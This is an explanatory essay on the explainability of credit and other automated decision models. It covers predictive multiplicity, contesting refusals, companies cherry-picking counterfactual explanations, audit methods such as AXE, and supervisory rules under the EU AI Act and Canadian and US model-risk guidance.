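Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models can give the same person different decisions. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts with. If a lender retrained its model with other choices, it might get an equally accurate one that made different decisions about some applicants.

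Suppose a lender trains 100 models in this way, and 30 would approve a particular applicant while 70 would refuse her. If the correct decision is to refuse, the 30 are wrong. If it is to approve, the 70 are wrong. Either way, at least 30% of the models are wrong about her. In general, for a model drawn at random,

P(wrong) ≥ min(P(approve), P(refuse))

With only 100 models, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

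It is tempting to conclude that the refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, but the theorem doesn't show this. Its probability covers all the models that the lender might have drawn, including those that would have approved her. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants on whom the models split 30 to 70, that only 50 of them should get a loan, and that a randomly chosen model decides each case. On average, the results would be:

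| Correct decision | Model approves | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (50 people) | 15 | **35** |
| Refuse (950 people) | **285** | 665 |

The 320 mistakes, shown in bold, make up 32% of the decisions, so the theorem holds. But only 35 of the 700 refusals (5%) are wrong. The other 285 mistakes are loans that the lender should not have made. If more of the 1,000 people deserved a loan, more of the refusals would be wrong, but nobody can work out how many from the split between the models.

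The theorem also assumes that every model is equally credible. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a lender may have good reason to prefer its own model, which would weaken the applicant's case. They want the comparison models to be a random sample of plausible ones, built without reference to the applicant. Otherwise a lender could train 100 near-copies of its model and report that they all agreed.

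Genuine agreement can also mislead, because the models all learned from the same records. If all 100 refuse the applicant, the minimum error is zero, but they could all be wrong. A lender that has rarely lent to people who moved recently could train any number of models that misjudge those people in the same way.

A split of 30 to 70 is a strong reason for a person to review the case, and the applicant can fairly complain that her loan depended partly on a random number. But she needs other evidence to show that the lender should have approved her.

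### Wrong records and overlooked facts

A customer has a much simpler case when the lender's data about her are wrong. If her correct details would have got her the loan, the lender should approve it, unless it wants to argue that its own model is unreliable. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this assuming that the model is correct. For the multiplicity theorem, they assume instead that the data are correct and the model is in doubt. A customer can't rely on either proof if her record is wrong and the model is also in doubt.

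Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in a customer's record. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt is too high for her income, but the bank's figure is wrong. If the bank told her the ratio she needed, she might notice that she already met it, but a counterfactual about some other feature would not help her find the error. The bank could instead show her its record. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her run the model on corrected details to see whether the decision changes.

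In the loan case, correcting a wrongly recorded address history would raise an applicant with a steady income and low debt from 50 to 90, but would leave the refused applicant at 50.

Overlooked evidence is any fact the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, she might produce earlier drafts of her essay. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan. A model predicts chronic fatigue for him because vegan diets are often low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the model may not apply to him even if it is accurate in general.

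Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence by citing the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of mistakes, provided the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. But the proof works only if the lender's minimum is a 50% chance of repayment, and most lenders would demand more.

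New evidence can serve a lender's aims and still lead it to refuse more people who would have repaid. Suppose a lender requires a 92% chance of repayment, and 200 similar applicants each have a 95% chance. It would approve them all, and 10 would default. New evidence then shows that 100 of them are certain to repay, while the others have only a 90% chance. The lender now refuses those others, 90 of whom would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 10 to 90. It may still be better off, because a lender with such a high minimum presumably considers a default far worse than a lost customer.

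A person who brings her own evidence also has to persuade the lender that it matters. Suppose the refused applicant showed that she had moved to escape a violent partner, and this persuaded the lender to treat her address history as long. She would still score 50 because of her debt, but she could then get the loan just by paying it down. Contesting one part of the decision would have made recourse possible on the other.

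According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. Their claim is most convincing for wrong data, since people can demand to see their personal data and have it corrected. The right to give one's point of view also fits overlooked evidence fairly well, though the lender may still refuse after hearing it. The claim is weakest for multiplicity, because the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the lender never applied the other models.

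### Whether the law should require a justification

Górski thinks that lenders can formally satisfy a right to explanation without helping customers, and he calls this a "regulatory fiction". Developers designed methods such as LIME and SHAP for their own use. A customer who learns that her age contributed 40% towards a refusal doesn't know whether the lender is allowed to consider age, or what she could do about it. In research that Górski draws on, even lawyers were unsure what to make of such results.

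He would therefore interpret the right to explanation to include a justification. The lender would have to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and connect them in an argument. He finds support in the wording of Article 18(8), which mentions the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. He also cites guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorse, under which a company should say what kinds of data it used and why they are relevant, how it built the customer's profile, and how it used that profile to reach the decision.

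This would give the loan applicant reasons she could dispute, much as Vredenburgh's right to explanation would, whereas a SHAP value of −20 does not.

But good reasons for a decision may have played no part in making it, and Górski, like Zerilli, would not require an account of the model's inner workings. He also thinks language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against false statements. Such a layer would be needed, because small models often reversed the reasons when they turned SHAP values into letters. Even a sincere and sound justification could omit that the customer has to change both her debt and her address history.

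The CJEU's wording offers a way to combine the two demands. A lender that must describe the procedure it actually applied can't substitute a defence written afterwards, but it could still add its reasons for thinking the procedure is good. A customer who wants to contest the decision needs both the description and the reasons.

### Letting customers ask their own questions

Huang and Grote agree that a single counterfactual is a weak basis for a challenge, but they think counterfactuals are worth keeping if customers can choose them. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of questions. The loan applicant would need only three: whether she would qualify with less debt, with a longer address history, or with both. She would then know more about how to qualify than she would from most refusal notices.

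Real models are harder to question. With 20 yes/no features, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs to try. The lender can't allow unlimited questions, because people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Customers may also not know what to ask, as Kyle Behm might not have realised that his bipolar disorder was relevant to the personality test.

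Huang and Grote therefore want customers to have background information, such as a short document describing the model's performance and the features that usually matter most. They also take up Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers with legal and statistical training, who would help people choose their questions and recognise a useful answer.

All this costs money, and people who learn how a model works may also learn to manipulate it. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, while Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that a company that can't support challenges to its decisions should perhaps not automate them. Some of the help would be cheap, however. A case worker could ask the loan applicant why she had moved, which she would never think to mention if she could only question the formula.

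## What a regulator can learn from a company's explanations

A regulator can demand thousands of a lender's decisions and sometimes the model itself. But the company being checked still produces the explanations, and it chooses the method, the settings and often which result to show. If the developer also judges whether the explanations are satisfactory and decides what to do about them, nobody outside the company can force a change. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, points out that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest.

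### When the two sides want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A team debugging its own model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan knows the customer may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one that gives the customer nothing to challenge.

One argument is that an explanation can justify trust or support a complaint only if it is true. People have an incentive to explain themselves truthfully when they will deal with each other again and when the other side can catch a false account. A refused customer gets one letter and can't test it, so neither condition holds. Bordt and colleagues add that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, because different methods describe different properties of the model. The company therefore has several defensible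 options when it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data, and the model itself.

Their experiments show how much room these choices leave:

- In the German credit records, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- They trained two models to predict how patients' diabetes would progress. The models were 71% and 74% accurate and agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction for the same patient quite differently.
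- For a typical credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision.
- On breast cancer data, many changes to a single measurement would have reversed a linear model's prediction. For a second model with a similarly low error rate, no such change existed.

The loan formula behaves the same way. If the lender dropped income from it, leaving 20 + 40BC, all eight decisions would stay the same. But the refused applicant's SHAP value for income, measured against someone only just approved, would fall from +30 to 0.

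The two diabetes models are different, so both sets of explanations could be accurate. But the company chose which model to use, and a regulator can't tell from the models' accuracy that it should have chosen the other one. These experiments measure how much freedom companies have, but not how often they abuse it. The abuse could be serious, because a company can make a discriminatory model produce harmless-looking explanations.

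### Choosing among true counterfactuals

A company can mislead people without telling them anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender that refuses Alice a loan. The lender tells her that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, and she later gets a loan by following the advice. But the lender would also have approved her if she had been a man. It had said that it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by its own rule it should have given her this explanation, which involves only one change.

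Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if a better one was available under the company's ranking rule. The definition is hard to enforce because a company can look at the candidates first and announce a rule afterwards. In another of their examples, a lender refuses a woman of 30 who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the changes that would have got her the loan are:

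| Changed application | Features changed | Distance from her real application |
|---|---|---|
| Male, income of €28,000 | **2** | 1.044 |
| Permanent job, income of €26,000, aged 31 | 3 | **1.025** |

If the lender chooses the explanation that changes the fewest features, it has to report the first. If it puts all the features on a common scale and chooses the explanation with the shortest distance, the second is slightly closer, and the lender reports an explanation that doesn't mention her sex. Both rules are standard, and an auditor would struggle to call either unreasonable.

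An auditor's ability to detect manipulated explanations depends on access. Hinns and colleagues first considered an auditor with the code, the model, the ranking rule and the random seeds (the numbers that make a random procedure repeatable). Using US census data, they simulated a company that secretly avoided any counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the company claimed to rank by distance, rerunning ten cases was enough to show that it had passed over better explanations. When it claimed to rank by the number of changes, the first ten cases revealed no problem because many candidates tied. Among the first 100 cases, eight explanations were worse than an available alternative. If 8% is typical, a random sample of ten would miss the problem 43% of the time, and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one worse explanation.

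Without the seeds, the auditor has to rely on averages, which were little help. Hinns and colleagues made 100 comparisons between runs that could change any feature and runs that avoided the sensitive ones. In 25 of them, avoiding sensitive features took fewer changes on average, so the company that was hiding something would have looked better on its own measure.

Customers or journalists who pool their letters, with no other access, can establish very little unless the company claims to use a simple type of model. Suppose it says it uses a linear scorecard, but it tells one applicant that a higher income would have won approval and another that a lower income would have. A linear scorecard counts extra income either for everyone or against everyone, so some part of the company's account is false.

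Even a perfect rerun shows only that the company could have produced its explanations the way it described. It can't show what else the company tried and left out. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to decide in advance, for each industry, how companies should generate and rank counterfactuals, and to stop companies from choosing their own seeds.

A lender may also have a good reason to leave sex out of its letters, since a customer can't act on it. A regulator who wants to know whether sex affects the model's decisions should have the model rerun with each applicant's sex changed, whatever the letters contain.

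### Comparing explanations with decisions

A regulator that can't run the model can still make a useful check if it has records of decisions and the explanations that went with them. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, start from the idea that the features an explanation calls important should help someone predict the model's output. Their method, AXE, works like this:

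1. Take one case and the features that its explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the real cases most similar to it on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for this one.
4. Repeat for every case and calculate the share of correct predictions.

Suppose an auditor has one copy of each of the eight possible loan applications. For each application, the auditor predicts the decision from all the applications that match it on the two features the lender named, counting a tie as half right. If the lender always names debt and address history, the score is 100%. If it always names income and debt, the score is 75%, which shows that the explanations leave something out. But any two features correctly predict the refused applicant's result, so the check can expose a misleading pattern across many letters without being able to detect a false reason in her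 letter.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, a measure for scoring explanations, on ten models that decided by race or sex alone, using lending and criminal justice data. Each test compared explanations that correctly named race or sex with ones that named something harmless. The correct explanations scored at least 0.955 out of 1, and the others scored at most 0.765. Two older measures, which alter the inputs and record how far the output moves, ranked the explanations wrongly in half of their tests.

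A model that decides by one feature is an easy test case, and real models are rarely so simple. AXE also gives credit to any feature that predicts the output, even if the model doesn't use it. If exactly the people with steady incomes had pensions, an explanation that wrongly named the pension would score as well as one that named income. AXE can show that race explains the decisions only if the records include race, and a regulator with such records could just compare approval rates by race.

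### Testing the model and its results

Bordt and colleagues argue that to check whether a company's explanations reflect how its model behaves, an examiner normally needs to run the model on cases of her own choosing. Once she can do that, she can look for discrimination directly, with her own data and tests, without relying on the company's explanations.

Direct tests can miss disparities too. Suppose 1,000 recent immigrants and 1,000 other people apply for loans under the formula. Only 20% of the immigrants have long address histories, compared with 70% of the others, and in both groups, half of the people with each kind of history have low debt. The lender approves 100 immigrants (10%) and 350 others (35%). If the examiner changed an applicant's immigration status and ran the formula again, the decision would stay the same, because the formula doesn't use immigration status. A SHAP value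 of zero for immigration status would be accurate. She can find the gap only by comparing approval rates. To judge whether the lender can justify it, she needs repayment records to find out whether a short address history predicts default, and perhaps internal emails to find out why the lender included address history.

| Check | What the regulator needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
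| Rerunning the company's stated procedure | Code, model, settings and seeds | Explanations that break the company's own rule | Alternatives the company left out |
| Comparing explanations with decisions | Records of cases, outputs and explanations | Named features that don't predict the outputs | Unused features that accompany the used ones |
| Changing inputs and rerunning the model | Permission to run the model | Direct use of race or sex | Other features that stand in for them |
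| Comparing outcomes between groups | Decisions, group membership and later results | Gaps in approvals or error rates | The cause of a gap |
| Inspecting code, data and internal records | Full access, expert staff and time | Bad data, design choices and motives | Effects that nobody noticed or wrote down |

Bordt and colleagues note that an examiner with full access to a system could retrain it with different settings and still have no grounds for saying which of several reasonable settings the company should have used. She may also be unable to properly examine a system built by a large team.

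Explanations are still useful to a regulator when an examiner can run the model. Customers act on the explanations they receive, so the regulator has to check those as well as the model. A US lender that gives applicants false reasons for denying them credit breaks the rules even if its model is fair. An accurate explanation can also help the examiner decide what to test, such as whether the model has a hidden penalty for owners of red sports cars.

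A duty to explain may also change what companies build. O'Shaughnessy quotes an officer at one lender who thought the US rules made developers consider whether they were comfortable telling the world what they relied on. The rules may also have led lenders to favour more readable models. This pressure is probably weaker when a company can choose a flattering explanation and doesn't expect anyone to check it.

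### What supervisors ask for

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation on a system's design, logic and performance. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) reports that providers must also give the organisations that use a system instructions on its purpose and limits, how to interpret its outputs and how people should oversee it. For credit scoring and hiring, these duties start on 2 December 2027. They don't require a particular explanation method. Bordt and colleagues, who read an early draft of the Act, thought it required openness about how a system works in general, but arguably not an explanation of each output.

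Medical devices that rely on AI can also count as high-risk if they need an outside assessment before sale. But the Act's individual right to an explanation doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for this reason, so many patients will depend on what the manufacturer tells the hospital. In 2024 the medical device regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published joint principles that ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when that is available. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles even if no one can explain the device's outputs.

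Financial supervisors have dealt with the problem for longer. They call it model risk, the danger of losses from a wrong or misused model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that few national authorities had specific guidelines on model risk, and that many of those guidelines never mention explainability. Explainability is implicit in other requirements, for instance that directors understand a model well enough to question it and that independent staff check whether its design makes sense. A complex AI model can easily fail to meet these requirements.

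Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), wrote its newer *Guideline E-23* (2025) with AI in mind. From 1 May 2027, institutions will have to keep an inventory of every model that carries more than negligible risk, rate each model's risk, and review the riskier ones more strictly. When they propose an AI model, they should consider how much explainability its use requires, whether a black-box model needs other controls, and whether it could produce biased results. They should also be able to trace where its data came from. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline doesn't prohibit any type of model.

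International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, is more specific about LIME and SHAP. Supervisors might allow an insurer to use a complex system only if it also uses tools like these, and they should recognise the tools' limits. If the risk is high or the tools are inadequate, the insurer could choose a simpler model, or use the complex one only to challenge and refine a traditional one. If nobody can explain a system well enough, the guidance recommends closer control of its data and more human oversight.

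Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance, provided the safeguards are adequate. When banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of risk, or set a minimum requirement that applies whatever the models calculate. A minimum limits the damage from a bad model even if every explanation of it is wrong. They also want supervisors to train their own staff to evaluate AI models.

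### Rating explanation methods against the AI Act

In April 2026, Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods best suit the AI Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation omits features that mattered and whether it stays stable when the input barely changes. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers revised every one using the literature. They weighted each property by how strongly they thought the Act required it.

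SHAP scored highest for all three groups of duties, with 0.80 out of 1 for the individual right to an explanation, 0.84 for instructions and oversight, and 0.76 for technical documentation. LIME received no rating above 3 on any property.

SHAP's lead depends on top ratings for faithfulness, both for naming only features that matter and for missing none. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP was usually about as accurate as guessing. If both ratings fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's score for the individual right to an explanation would drop to 0.67, just behind a method that reports anchors and level with three others. Sovrano and colleagues found that their rankings held when they changed the legal weights, but they didn't report testing changes to the ratings.

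They warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The scores assume that someone is using the method carefully. Their rating for resistance to manipulation covers inputs designed to mislead, but not the separate danger that a company may prefer one explanation to another.

### When the company wants the truth too

Bordt and colleagues do not object to post-hoc explanations when everyone involved wants the same thing. A scientist looking for patterns in data has no reason to pick a flattering explanation, and a firm developing a skin cancer tool with doctors wants its explanations to help the doctors. Explanations in these cases may still be wrong, but nobody has chosen them because they are hard to challenge.

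SR 11-7, the 2011 US guidance on model risk, was meant to create similar conditions inside banks. It called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent staff who have the skill to find faults and enough influence to get them fixed. It also warned that a single test is rarely enough. O'Shaughnessy thinks explanations suit this kind of process well, because staff can combine several inconclusive pieces of evidence and don't need any one method to prove that a model complies with a rule.

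A company's interests can match the regulator's on one question and conflict on another. A bank loses money if its model underestimates the risk of default, so it has good reason to use SHAP honestly to look for that fault. It has less reason to look for evidence that the model treats women unfairly, especially if the evidence could end up in court. A supervisor might reasonably give more weight to the bank's explanations on the first subject than on the second. Supervisors also deal with the same banks for years, unlike a customer who receives a single letter, so a bank that misleads them risks its reputation, but only if they are able to find out.

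### Who takes the blame

Even an honest explanation can affect whom people hold responsible for a bad decision. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that post-hoc explanations draw attention away from developers. An algorithm that appears to give reasons may look like an agent that deserves the blame. People who learn what would have changed a decision may also seem to have controlled it. If the lender writes that it would have approved the applicant with less debt and a longer address history, the refusal sounds like her own doing, even though the lender chose to give points for those two things only in combination.

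The evidence for this worry is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed algorithms for bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, and others in which people relied too heavily on systems that provided explanations. They report no experiment comparing how much people blame the same system with and without explanations.

The worry applies to users as well, since a doctor or loan officer is closest to the decision when something goes wrong. A manufacturer could argue that the doctor saw the heatmap and should have noticed the fault. But in the JAMA experiment, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models, so few doctors could have met that standard. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes a wider version of the problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It concludes that developers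 have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee calls for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator.

Lima and colleagues also want binding rules, because a company could voluntarily offer explanations to avoid stricter regulation. They prefer readable models, which developers have to understand while building them. They want companies to test explanations on the people who will receive them and to keep records from the moment someone commissions a system. In the loan case, a regulator could learn from such records who set the pass mark at 60 and who decided to count address history, information that SHAP values don't contain.
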